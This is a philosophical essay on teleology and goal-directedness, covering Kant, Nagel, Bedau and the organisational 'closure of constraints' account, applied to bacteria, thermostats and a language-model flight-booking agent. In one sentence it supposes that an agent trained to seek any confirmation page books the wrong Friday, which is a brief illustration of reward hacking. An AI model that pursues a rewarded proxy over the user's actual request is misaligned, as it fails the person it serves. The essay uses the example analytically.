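# Teleological and constraint-based accounts of goal-directedness, and their application to artificial systems

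## What does it mean for a system to have a goal?

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by its end or purpose, as when a physiologist explains heart valves by saying that they stop blood from flowing backwards. The word also means being directed at an end. Plato located the source of such ends in the mind of a divine craftsman, and Aristotle located it in living things themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). Most theorists since Darwin have tried to keep purposes in biology without appealing to a divine craftsman. In 1943 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), and two co-authors extended teleology to machines that correct their own errors.

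The word "goal" is now used in at least two ways. Some philosophers of biology hold that a system has a goal of its own when its activity maintains the conditions that make that activity possible. People who work on artificial intelligence more often mean a target that a system optimises, or one that an observer can use to predict what the system will do. Three cases show how much these uses can differ.

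A bacterium swims towards sugar without a brain or any representation of where the sugar is. It changes direction more often when the sugar concentration falls than when it rises, so on average it drifts towards the sugar. It then uses the sugar to fuel its swimming and to rebuild itself.

A householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. It switches the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer. The thermostat would last just as long if it were set to 15 degrees.

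A user asks a language-model agent (a program built around a text-generating model) to book a direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent searches, compares fares and fills in forms. When one airline's site rejects the payment, the agent tries another airline.

### Goals, functions and norms

Most people would readily say that each of these has a goal. They would also say that the thermostat's sensor has a function, which is a different claim. A function is what a part or trait is for, while goals belong to activities and the systems that carry them out. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

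A single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Okasha uses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. An experimenter with a lamp can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so Wright called constant light the goal. The function is the benefit this brings, which Wright thought was a steady oxygen supply and Okasha thinks is more likely escape from predators. Presumably the experimenter could move the lamp so that the plankton kept the light constant but lost the benefit.

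Talk of goals and functions also involves norms, or standards by which a thing can succeed or fail. Physics does not supply these standards. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a paper on naturalised teleology, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Philippe Huneman. The laws of physics explain both a healthy chick and a malformed one that cannot live, and they give the healthy one no special status. Biologists nevertheless call one development normal and the other defective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually want a theory of function, among other things, to allow for malfunction and to exclude accidental benefits, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, from counting as functions. But on Robert Cummins's account, a heart too damaged to keep the blood circulating does not have the function of circulating blood, so it is not failing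 at that function.

### The marble in the bowl

Many things reliably end up in one place without having a goal. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if nudged. This is a problem for the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of goal-directedness, because the marble meets both of his criteria. It has plasticity, which means that it can reach the end state from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence, which means that it makes up for disturbances along the way.

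In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and examines attempts to repair the definition. Nagel added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not determine the values of the others. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the local temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, yet nobody would say that the pendulum has a goal. One might then require two independent forces that restore the end state. Bedau responds by putting a magnet under a steel bob, so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back, and the pendulum still has no goal.

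Nagel later proposed a subtler requirement, that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the system's own structure and not just from the laws of nature. A governor, for example, is a device that holds a steam engine to a steady speed. Unhitching it removes the link between engine speed and correction, but smashing the bowl also stops the marble from returning.

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's return benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would roll in the same way, but its rolling would benefit the animal, and the organ would have a function. For Bedau, the beneficiary must have interests of its own. A plant has such interests, but the vortex in a draining bath does not, even though it needs a steady supply of water to last.

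All of this relies on a shared sense of which systems obviously lack goals, and that sense may be a poor guide. Nahas and Sachs report in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* that the biologist Dan McShea treats persistence and plasticity as matters of degree. On his view, the spread of sugar in the water explains why a bacterium swims as it does, rather than the bacterium's inner organisation. Okasha doubts that behaviour alone can settle whether a system has a goal. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up, and it seems to have a goal even though there is no end state for it to reach. He thinks that if goal-directed processes really form one kind, they most likely share an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring the process about. If they don't, people may be projecting goals onto processes that merely remind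 them of deliberate action.

### The watch and the tree

Bedau's beneficiary can be the system itself or someone else. The householder benefits from the thermostat, while the bacterium itself benefits from finding sugar. An extrinsic goal is one that a designer or user sets for a system and that is distinct from the system's own existence. An intrinsic goal is one that matters to the existence of the system that has it.

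The distinction goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant imagines someone who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country. That person will conclude that someone with the idea of a hexagon drew it, not the wind or the sea. An artefact has this kind of purpose, in which a maker's idea of the whole comes first and determines what the parts are and how they fit together.

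Kant sets a further condition for living things. In section 64, he writes that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces other trees and so continues its species. It grows by turning raw material into a substance that nothing outside the tree could supply. Its parts also keep each other alive, since the tree produces its leaves but dies if repeatedly stripped of them.

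Section 65 turns this into two conditions. The parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, which is true of a watch as well as a tree. The parts must also produce one another. A watch does not meet this second condition, because one wheel moves the next but does not make it. A watch also does not replace missing parts, repair itself or build other watches.

Kant also denies that usefulness alone shows purpose. The retreating sea left sandy ground that suits pine trees, but this is no reason to think the sea left it for the pines. Likewise, the fact that oxen eat grass is no reason to think that grass exists for them. A chain of useful things involves a purpose only if something in the chain is a purpose on other grounds.

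The thermostat is like the watch, while the bacterium is like the tree because it builds its own parts and divides into more bacteria. The flight-booking agent at first seems like the watch, since engineers built it and a traveller gave it its task. Modern accounts disagree about whether anything about how it works or how it came about could make it like the tree instead.

### Why Kant kept purposes out of science

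Kant did not think he had explained the tree. He recognised two kinds of causal connection. In the ordinary kind, causes produce effects in a series that runs only one way. In the other, the idea of an effect leads someone to bring it about. For example, a house produces rent for its owner, but the thought of that rent led someone to build the house.

For Kant, a tree fits neither mechanical explanation nor explanation by design. Mechanical explanation, as he understood it, derives a whole from the powers of its parts, but in an organism the parts seem to depend on the whole. As far as we know, a whole shapes its parts beforehand only when a maker has an idea of it. Explaining nature by such a maker would mean leaving natural science for theology, and crediting matter itself with aims would, in his view, contradict what matter is. He concluded that the organisation of living things is not,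 strictly speaking, analogous to any causality we know.

In section 75, Kant therefore claimed only that human minds cannot make sense of how an organism is produced without thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He did not claim that only such a cause could have produced it. Purpose, for him, is a "regulative" concept, a rule for conducting inquiry. Anatomists need it because they would not know what to look for if they did not assume that each organ is there for something, but it is not part of the explanation they finally give. Kant allowed that an intellect unlike ours might find a wholly mechanical ground for organisms, but he denied that any human being could hope to understand the production of a blade of grass in that way.

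Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, identify two traditions that developed from this position. Followers of the first treat purpose as an aid to research and often add that Darwin supplied the mechanical explanation Kant thought impossible. Followers of the second see the self-producing tree as Kant's real discovery and want to establish its purposiveness as a fact of nature. Gambarotto and Nahas think the second tradition deserves more attention, though they grant that nobody has yet settled how to turn it into an acceptable scientific theory.

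### How an effect could explain its cause

Any theory that treats purposes as real has to deal with a difficulty about time. "The bacterium swims in order to reach the sugar" seems to explain the swimming by a later event, but causes don't come after their effects, and the bacterium may die before it reaches the sugar. The difficulty goes away with people, because a landlord who builds a house to collect rent thinks of the rent before building. The same answer works for a thermostat, whose designer and owner both had a room temperature in mind, but not for the bacterium, because nobody had the sugar in mind.

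A second form of the problem does not involve the future. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, sets out Thomas Teufel's argument about wholes that are supposed to cause their own parts. A tree's parts change between spring and autumn. If it remains strictly the same thing, it is both the cause and the effect of its own parts, and self-causation is no easier to accept than backward causation. If the change makes it a different thing, then one object has simply given rise to a later one, which is ordinary mechanism and involves no purpose. Teufel concludes that intrinsic purposes in nature are a myth. For Cuciniello, the argument means that defenders of such purposes must say what stays the same in an organism while its material and even its form change.

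Wright stated the general puzzle compactly in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. On this definition, pumping explains why the heart is there, even though the heart has to be there to pump. An account of function therefore has to explain how to avoid this circularity.

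One answer is that a system has a goal because of its history of selection. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners survive and breed. Another is that the goal depends on the system's present organisation. The heart's pumping feeds its own tissue as well as the rest of the body, and so helps keep the heart in existence. A third is that no special cause is needed, and we are right to speak of a goal whenever doing so helps an observer predict or investigate the system.

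### What a learning machine consists of

Applying these answers to the booking agent requires some knowledge of how engineers build such systems. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds the results, and passes on a transformed sum. The multipliers and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which determine how it responds to any input.

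The weights begin as more or less random numbers. A training program feeds the network examples, scores its output by a formula called the training objective, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first objective is usually to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing.

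Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each attempt receives a numerical reward. The reward may come from an automatic check or from another model trained on human ratings. The training program changes the weights to make the choices that led to high reward more probable. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything the system has observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the network with its trained weights, and the actions are pieces of text.

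A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools and memory. Software gives the model its instructions and a record of events so far. The model outputs text, some of which is a command, such as a flight search. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout the booking while the record grows.

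"The agent's goal" could therefore mean several things. It could mean the traveller's instruction, which is a sentence in the record. It could mean the training objective or the reward, which belong to an earlier process and which nobody ordinarily computes while the agent is looking for flights. Or it could mean whatever the policy tends towards, which might match neither the instruction nor what the developers intended. If training rewarded any confirmation page, for example, the agent might book the wrong Friday. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post from the AI-safety literature, distinguishes a behavioural sense of goal-directedness, in which ascribing a goal helps to predict what a system does, from a mechanistic sense, which concerns how the system represents and uses a goal. Watching the agent book a hundred flights would provide good evidence about its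 goals in the behavioural sense, but somebody would have to look inside the network to learn about them in the mechanistic sense.

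## How can a system's own existence be its goal?

On the organisational account, living things have goals of their own because the activity of their parts helps to maintain those parts, as a heart's pumping helps to keep the heart in existence. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, sum up the idea in the slogan that biological systems "are what they do". A cell's activity maintains the conditions the cell needs to exist, and in their view those conditions are the goal of the activity. A knife also has a purpose, but cutting things does not help to keep the knife in existence.

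But a loop alone isn't enough to make a system goal-directed. Water that evaporates from the sea comes back as rain, and few people think the sea has a goal. Defenders of the account must specify what kind of loop an organism contains, and the current answer took about fifty years to work out.

### From steady states to closure

The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard noticed that animals keep their internal conditions steady while their surroundings change, and thought this steadiness serves the animal's existence. In 1929 Walter Cannon developed this idea into homeostasis. The cyberneticians then described homeostasis in terms of feedback loops, in which a mechanism detects that a variable has strayed and corrects it.

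Mossio and Bich think that explaining goals by feedback leaves out what is special about organisms. Cybernetics defines a mechanism's goal as the range within which it holds a variable. The definition is the same whether a householder chose that range or an animal needs it to survive. A feedback mechanism also has to exist before it can steady anything, and feedback doesn't explain how the mechanism came to exist. An organism makes and repairs the parts that do the steadying.

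The psychologist Jean Piaget gave the first coherent statement of this alternative in 1967. An organism is open to matter and energy, which must keep flowing through it or it dies, but it is also closed, because its components form a circular network in which each helps to rebuild the others. Piaget called this circularity organisational closure. He thought it could replace final causes with a kind of causation that science can accept.

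The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built on the same distinction in the early 1970s. They coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, for the way a living system continually produces its own components. Yet they rejected teleology, holding that autopoietic systems have no goals and that talk of purposes is at best a useful aid to research. They objected to biologists who credited the genome alone with directing the organism, because they thought this ignored everything else that holds an organism together. They also objected to appeals to evolutionary history, which in their view explains nothing about how an individual organism works. Varela later took a friendlier view of purpose, and *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela 2002) argues for a rediscovery of teleological thinking.

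### Rosen's mapping and Kauffman's engine

Piaget, Maturana and Varela left it unclear what is closed when an organism is also open. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen answered with a distinction adapted from Aristotle. The material cause of a thing is what it comes from, and its efficient cause is what brings it about. Rosen wrote this as a mapping, f: A → B. In a reaction that an enzyme speeds up, A is the set of starting molecules, B is the set of products, and f is the enzyme. The reaction turns the starting molecules into the products but leaves the enzyme ready to act again.

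But enzymes wear out, so f needs a cause as well. In Rosen's mathematics, one mapping can produce another. Suppose g: M → f stands for the cell's protein-building machinery, which makes the enzyme from a supply of amino acids, M. Then something must make g, and something must make the maker of g. This series could go on for ever, it could lead outside the system, as it does with a watch, or it could form a loop, in which the system makes all the makers. Rosen claimed that a material system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient ...", which means the system itself produces every efficient cause within it. Its raw materials can still come from outside.

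Rosen also included final causes in this circle. If x is the efficient cause of y, he counted y as the final cause of x, because y contributes to the existence of x. He describes which components depend on which and leaves out the order of events, so his account does not require causes to act backwards in time.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, accept most of this but find it too abstract to guide research, because it does not identify the efficient causes in a real cell. To identify them, they turn to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who started from the physics of engines. Kauffman treats work as a constrained release of energy. Hot gas that escapes into the open air only warms its surroundings, but the same gas in a cylinder can push a piston. The cylinder and piston are constraints that channel the energy. Someone else built them, and running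 the engine does not rebuild them. In an organism, however, part of the work goes into rebuilding the constraints that make the work possible. Kauffman calls this the work-constraint cycle.

The cycle explains how a system could do the work needed to maintain itself, but not how a large number of constraints fit together. Montévil and Mossio describe this by treating Rosen's efficient causes as constraints. Their notion of closure is one of several in current use. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, and complain that people often confuse closure with mere feedback or with chemical cycles. They prefer the notion of closure as a circle of efficient causes, which is close to Rosen's.

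### The definitions

A process is a change in matter or energy, such as a chemical reaction or a flow of current. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and that the process leaves unaltered over the time it takes. Montévil and Mossio make this exact. Take a process in which A becomes B. A structure C is a constraint on A → B, at a time scale τ, if and only if it meets two conditions:

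1. At the scale τ, the process under C's influence differs from the process without C, as far as B is concerned.
2. At the scale τ, all the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

They state both conditions in terms of symmetry, meaning that some transformation leaves the relevant aspects of a thing unchanged. C breaks a symmetry between the two versions of the process, and C itself is symmetric over time. The time scale is the characteristic pace of the process, such as the time blood takes to travel once round the body, though the process may continue for much longer.

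Blood vessels meet the conditions for being a constraint on oxygen transport. Without them, oxygen would spread by diffusion instead of being carried close to every cell. Their shape does not change in the time blood takes to carry oxygen from the lungs to the cells, although the body grows new vessels over longer periods. An enzyme similarly constrains a reaction. It binds to other molecules and may gain or lose electrons during the reaction, but it returns to its original state by the end and decays only over a much longer time. A vessel or enzyme is therefore a constraint only relative to a particular process and time scale, and at other scales it is the product of other processes.

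On this definition a constraint passes no matter or energy to the process. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, although it seems to push the blood. The energy was already stored in chemical form in the heart's muscle cells, which use it up, so it belongs to the process. The constraint is the heart's architecture, meaning the shape of the organ, the fibres in its cells and the tissue that conducts its electrical signals. This architecture directs the energy into moving blood and is much the same after a beat as before it. Constraints usually act on processes that would be possible without them. For example, a reaction might happen without its enzyme, but it would take centuries.

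Constraints wear out, so something has to replace or repair them. A constraint C₁ at scale τ₁ depends on a constraint C₂ at scale τ₂ when C₂ constrains a process that produces aspects of C₁ that C₁ needs to act as a constraint. C₂ is then "generative" for C₁. For example, ribosomes assemble proteins by following a strand of messenger RNA. This process uses up neither the ribosomes nor the strand, so an enzyme made this way depends on both.

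The dependence is direct if C₂ acts at the last stage of producing at least one relevant aspect of C₁. In animal and plant cells, new proteins mature in a separate compartment after the ribosome assembles them. The messenger RNA therefore affects a protein's final shape only indirectly, though it directly affects how many copies the cell makes.

A set of constraints has closure when it meets three conditions:

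1. Every constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. For every constraint in the set, at least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly.
3. Nobody could divide the set into two sets that each have closure.

The last condition prevents two separate systems from counting as one. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. Each person relies on the others, but meat has to go through further processes before it maintains anyone's body. The group meets the first two conditions but fails the last, because it divides into people who each have closure.

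An organism with closure still relies on many outside constraints that it does nothing to maintain, and these belong to its environment. Montévil and Mossio think that every organism has closure but that something with closure need not be an organism, so they do not define life by closure.

### A cell with three constraints

According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a free-living cell must produce all the large molecules it needs from outside matter and energy, keep them working inside a suitable enclosed space, and assemble them in a way that preserves its ability to do all this. A toy version with three constraints is enough to show closure. The machinery that assembles proteins is taken as given in this version, though a real cell has to make that too, and the time scales are round figures for illustration.

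The membrane, a thin double layer of fatty molecules called lipids, keeps the chemistry inside the cell different from the chemistry outside. Over about an hour the cell replaces its worn-out proteins, and the new ones take their proper shape only in the membrane or inside the cell.

The enzyme sits on the inner face of the membrane, where it converts unfinished lipids into finished ones at a rate of about one per second.

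The transport channel is a protein that spans the membrane and lets small nutrient molecules through, each in about a thousandth of a second. The cell makes lipids and proteins from these nutrients.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time scale | Depends directly on | Depends indirectly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Replacement of worn-out proteins | An hour | Enzyme, which finishes the lipids | Channel, which admits raw material for lipids |
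| Enzyme | Finishing of lipids | A second | Membrane, which maintains the chemistry in which the enzyme folds | Channel, which admits raw material for proteins |
| Channel | Entry of nutrients | A thousandth of a second | Membrane, in which the channel takes its working shape | Enzyme, which keeps up the membrane |

The set of three constraints has closure. Each constraint depends directly on another and has another that depends on it. The three also can't be divided into two closed sets, because one of those sets would contain a single constraint with no other to depend on.

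The table also illustrates Montévil and Mossio's general result that any closed set must include some constraints that depend on slower ones and some that depend on faster ones. The enzyme and the channel each depend on something slower than themselves, while the membrane depends on something much faster. If every constraint depended on a slower one, following the dependences round the loop would lead back to a constraint slower than itself. The membrane's hour-long stability depends on a reaction that takes a second, which is possible only because many copies of the enzyme repeat the reaction steadily.

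Now suppose a poison blocks every channel. Nutrients stop entering at once. The enzyme goes on finishing lipids for some minutes from material already in the cell, until it is still intact but has nothing to work on. Over the following hours the membrane's lipids break down and nothing replaces them, so the membrane starts to leak. The chemistry inside the cell drifts towards the chemistry outside. The remaining enzymes lose their shape or float away, and new proteins can no longer fold. Washing out the poison at this stage would not save the cell, because the membrane is no longer sound enough to hold working channels.

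Cuciniello compares this kind of failure to falling dominoes. A smaller disturbance may not cause it. If the poison blocked only a few channels, the others could let in enough material for the cell to replace the blocked ones. A watch that loses a wheel stops, but its other wheels stay intact. Mossio and Bich make the same point about computers, whose components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

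### From closure to goal, norm and function

So far this is a description of causes, and nothing in it mentions a purpose. Mossio and Bich argue that purpose comes with it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A system with closure maintains, through its own activity, conditions on which its existence depends.
2. When a system does this, those conditions are the goal of its activity.
3. So a system with closure has an intrinsic goal, namely its own conditions of existence.
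4. This goal matters to the system, because the system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.
5. What a system must do in order to go on existing is what it is supposed to do, so its conditions of existence are also its norms.
6. A part has a function when it makes its own distinct contribution to the system's maintenance of itself.
7. Every constraint in a closed set makes such a contribution, so every one of them has a function.

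The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which moves from the fact that a system keeps itself going to the claim that this is what its activity is for. Premise 1 concerns the sort of thing physiologists can test, such as whether the toy cell's channel really helps to maintain its membrane. And once the cell has a goal, it is natural to say that the channel's function is to let in nutrients.

Mossio and Bich offer two arguments for this view. First, it gives a clear account of how organisms differ from artefacts, because an organism's goal and its existence are "one and the same thing", whereas a knife's goal lies outside the knife, in how people use it. Second, theories based on natural selection use a similar strategy, since they also identify a trait's purpose with effects that help explain why the trait exists. Anyone who accepts this reasoning across generations can hardly object in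 principle to applying it within a single life.

This premise is optional, however. Maturana and Varela described organisms as systems that produce themselves and denied, without contradiction, that such systems have goals. Mossio and Bich reply that giving up teleology altogether may obscure how organisms differ from everything else. This seems weak, because the term "autopoiesis" itself named a difference between organisms and other things, and a biologist can recognise a special pattern of causes without calling it a purpose.

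Bedau requires that a goal benefit something with interests of its own, which raises a related doubt. Closure identifies the cell as a possible beneficiary, since the cell's activity maintains the cell, but it doesn't show that continuing to exist is good for the cell. Anyone who doesn't already believe that a bacterium has an interest in survival will want an argument for premise 2.

The step to norms in premise 5 faces the same difficulty more acutely. A sandcastle must stay damp or it will crumble, but it violates no norm by drying out. A cell differs in that it helps to produce what it needs, but the question is why this should turn a necessary condition into a standard. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, considers several readings of the argument from conditions of existence and concludes that it does not provide the straightforward link between organisation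 and norms that its defenders promise. Corti suggests that they might do better to stipulate the link.

"The cell is supposed to let in nutrients" would then mean, by definition, that the cell needs to let them in to keep its closure. Biologists could still use this definition to tell a working channel from a blocked one, and anyone who applied it correctly would get the same answer. But they would not have discovered that nature contains standards, and the prospect of such a discovery was part of the account's appeal. Cuciniello defends the account on other points but calls its view of norms contentious and does not defend that view.

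### Can a whole cause its own parts?

Another objection concerns premise 1. Kant's tree was supposed to produce its parts as well as consist of them, and the organisational account makes a similar claim about cells. Teufel's argument against such wholes, in *Wholes that cause their parts*, applies to both. In Cuciniello's reconstruction, the argument starts from two assumptions about mechanism. The first is that a whole remains the same whole only as long as it has the same parts. The second is that parts can determine a whole at a single moment, by composing it, but a whole cannot determine its parts in that way.

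Given these assumptions, a self-producing whole would have to meet three requirements. It must exist before the parts it causes. It must be the same whole that those parts later make up, because otherwise the causation would not be circular. And it must not be both the cause and the effect of its own effects.

The toy cell faces the same dilemma as the tree that changes between spring and autumn. Between nine o'clock and ten, it makes new lipids for its membrane. If it is still strictly the same cell at ten, it has caused itself, and if it is a different one, there is no circle. A defender changes the meaning of "the whole" if they try to keep the circle without self-causation by treating the cell as more than its parts when it acts and as nothing more than its parts when it results from them.

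The philosophers of biology DiFrisco and Gawne raise a simpler objection, which Cuciniello also reports. They argue that when people say an organism controls its daily rhythms or flees from a predator, some particular part, such as a group of neurons or genes, is always doing the controlling. They deny that "the whole system regulates this process" is even a well-formed causal statement. Their main target is people who treat organisms as agents, and they allow that the organisational account may be a defensible kind of holism.

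Cuciniello answers them by rejecting the idea that a whole acts on its parts from above. On this view, saying that the channel depends on the whole cell only means that it depends on the other constraints and on how they are related. In the toy cell, the channel depends on the membrane, which depends on the enzyme.

The reply to Teufel builds on this. Cuciniello proposes that the relevant whole consists of constraints in their relations to each other, rather than a particular collection of molecules, which could never stay the same because matter constantly flows through a cell. The membrane contains different lipids at ten o'clock than at nine, but it and the enzyme still depend on each other. The whole that acts at nine is therefore the same as the whole that results at ten, even though at each time it consists only of its parts, suitably related.

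Montévil and Mossio take a period long enough for every constraint to have acted, and describe the network of dependences over that period as a single "block" without a before and after. Cuciniello argues that this is more than a convenient fiction, because constraints do not act one after another. Over an hour, the membrane continuously influences protein folding while each enzyme completes thousands of reactions, so it would be misleading to ask whether the membrane or the enzyme acts first.

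This answers DiFrisco and Gawne well, but it is a less complete reply to Teufel. When a bacterium divides, its two daughters can have exactly the same pattern of dependence, but they are two bacteria. So the ten o'clock cell must share more than the same relations with the nine o'clock cell to be the same cell. The two must also be continuously connected, and the timeless description leaves that out. Once time is included, each step is one part acting on another, which Teufel would regard as ordinary mechanism. A naturalist should welcome this, because premise 1 then requires no strange causes, but it also means that all of the purpose has to come from premise 2.

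In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) defend the more ambitious claim that an organism as a whole can be a cause. They offer eight criteria for when it is, including persistence, activity that starts from within, and integration of the whole system. If they are right, Cuciniello has conceded more than necessary. Closure alone would not establish their conclusion, though, because the mutual dependence of parts meets at most some of the eight criteria.

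### The price of the defence

Cuciniello's defence covers what the paper calls the minimal model, in which a system maintains a stable organisation, and Cuciniello accepts that it has limits. One is that it does not eliminate self-causation. Cuciniello rules out causes that act from the future but endorses the claim that an organism is, in Kant's phrase, cause and effect of itself. This claim is harmless if it means only that each constraint depends on others that depend on it.

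The minimal model also allows a system only one goal, which is to keep its own organisation as it is. The bacterium *E. coli* shows what a teleological explanation adds to a mechanistic one. It changes which sugars it digests according to what is available. A mechanistic explanation describes the proteins that switch the relevant genes on and off. The teleological explanation is that they do so to keep the bacterium viable as its food changes. In the minimal model, every teleological explanation refers to the system maintaining itself, because each constraint acts to maintain the others, and so itself.

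The model allows some change. When a person loses a kidney, the other grows larger and meets the needs of the rest of the body, which preserves the overall pattern of dependence. A caterpillar that turns into a moth is much harder to accommodate, because the pattern itself changes. Later versions of the account try to deal with such cases through regulatory control, a system's capacity to change its own internal workings in response to circumstances so that it persists. Cuciniello doubts that they have yet shown how to do so without losing the advantages of the minimal model.

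The caterpillar also shows that the goal is ambiguous. Organisational theorists sometimes identify an organism's goal with its existence and sometimes with the particular conditions its existence depends on. Cuciniello notes that the two amount to the same thing as long as the organisation is stable. But they differ when a caterpillar turns into a moth, because the insect stays in existence by doing away with the conditions that kept the caterpillar alive.

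## Do flames and water cycles have goals too?

The organisational account bases goals on self-maintenance, and several lifeless things, such as flames and water cycles, seem to maintain themselves. Defenders of the account disagree about which of them do. The disagreement also matters for machines, because a machine that maintained itself would have a goal of its own under this account.

### The water cycle

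Clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes to form new clouds. Each helps to maintain the others and so, indirectly, itself. According to Mossio and Bich, the philosopher Georg Toepfer counts such circular systems as teleological even though they are not biological. Mossio and Bich disagree. If every causal circle had a goal, having a goal would not distinguish organisms from systems like the water cycle.

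Constraint-based accounts separate the water cycle from a cell by distinguishing processes from constraints. The water cycle is a chain of processes in which river water becomes lake water and then cloud. The slopes and basins that direct the water are constraints, and the cycle does not produce them, whereas a cell produces its own constraints.

Rivers carve their beds, so the water cycle does help to shape the ground. Mossio and Bich accept this but answer that the cycle would exist even if rivers never altered their beds, because water would still evaporate, fall as rain and run downhill. A cell, by contrast, would fall apart if it stopped making its membrane and enzymes.

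This answer works for the water cycle as a whole but is less convincing for a single river in a gorge. Over a day, the rock channels the water without noticeably changing, so it counts as a constraint, and the river produced that constraint by cutting the gorge over thousands of years. The river still lacks closure, which requires at least two constraints that depend on each other. But it would not run there in that form if earlier water had not carved the rock, so its effect on its bed matters to its existence.

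In an earlier paper, *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) take a more generous view of the water cycle, allowing that it may maintain itself and denying only that its parts have functions.

### Flames and convection cells

A candle flame is a harder case, because it helps to keep itself going. It vaporises the wax it burns and keeps the temperature high enough for burning. It also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases.

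When a liquid is heated strongly enough from below, billions of molecules start to circulate together in hexagonal convection cells, also known as Bénard cells. Each cell turns in the opposite direction to its neighbours. The molecules' movements make up the cell, and the cell determines which way its molecules travel. Physicists call flames, convection cells and hurricanes dissipative structures, which are ordered patterns that arise spontaneously while energy flows through a system.

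In 2009 Mossio and colleagues held that flames and water cycles have goals. They used "closure" for any circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale activity that generates it, a looser meaning than in later versions of the account. They thought one could legitimately explain why the combustion reactions in a candle exist by saying that they generate a flame, which maintains the conditions for combustion. They also thought such systems have norms, since a flame must behave in certain ways or go out.

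Five years later Mossio and Bich treated the question as open. Some theorists, including Mark Bickhard, hold that dissipative structures help to maintain themselves. Others reply that outside conditions, such as the heat under the liquid, fully explain the pattern, and that observers project self-maintenance onto it.

The answer may differ for flames and convection cells. A lit candle and an unlit one can have the same wax, wick and air, so those conditions don't determine whether there is a flame. Someone has to light the candle, and then the flame keeps itself alight. Convection cells, however, form again after someone destroys them by stirring the liquid, as long as the heating continues. The outside conditions therefore seem to explain why there are cells, though not why a particular cell turns clockwise.

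Even the flame fits the later definitions awkwardly, because it heats the wax and a constraint is supposed to pass on no energy. A defender would have to say that the constraint is the flame's steady shape, just as the heart's constraint is its architecture.

Mossio and Bich accept that if dissipative structures constrain themselves, they have intrinsic goals. They add that these goals would be minimal, because a flame would produce only one constraint, outside conditions would still determine most of its behaviour, and its parts would have no functions. This is consistent, since the step from self-maintenance to purpose does not depend on how complex the system is. But it also means that having an intrinsic goal does little to distinguish one system from another. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a flame about to go out in a draught is failing at something also has a reason to doubt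 the step from self-maintenance to purpose in bacteria.

### The gas leak and the panic attack

The philosopher Justin Garson thinks the organisational account is too liberal because it implies functions where there plainly are none. Rider describes two of Garson's examples in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*. In the first, a gas leak in a laboratory knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it, so the leak continues, but nobody would say that knocking out scientists is its function. The second is panic disorder. Panic attacks make a person more nervous and alter their adrenal system, which makes further attacks more likely. The disorder therefore helps to perpetuate itself, though it looks like a clear case of something going wrong.

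Garson criticises a simplified version of the account, on which a trait has a function if what it does helps the trait persist within a lifetime or multiply across generations. The 2009 account by Mossio and colleagues is more demanding, because it grants a trait a function only if the trait helps maintain the system's organisation and that organisation in turn produces and maintains the trait. The system must also be differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways. A heart meets these conditions because it keeps the body going, the body grows and maintains it, and it does a different job from the lungs. The many kinds of molecule in a flame do not meet them, because they all contribute to a single pattern.

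The gas leak has no functions on this account because it produces no differentiated parts, such as a heart or a lung. But the account requires differentiation only for functions, not for goals. If self-maintenance is enough for a goal, we still have to ask whether the leak has the goal of continuing.

Mossio and Bich could answer, as they did about rivers, that the pipe, the hole and the pressure are enough to explain the leak, which would continue whether or not the gas could knock anyone out. That is true in an empty building, but in a busy laboratory someone would seal the leak if the gas were harmless, so the gas's effect on people helps explain why the leak is still there. Mossio and colleagues say that self-maintenance is always relative to an environment, which makes it hard for them to dismiss the busy laboratory as a special case.

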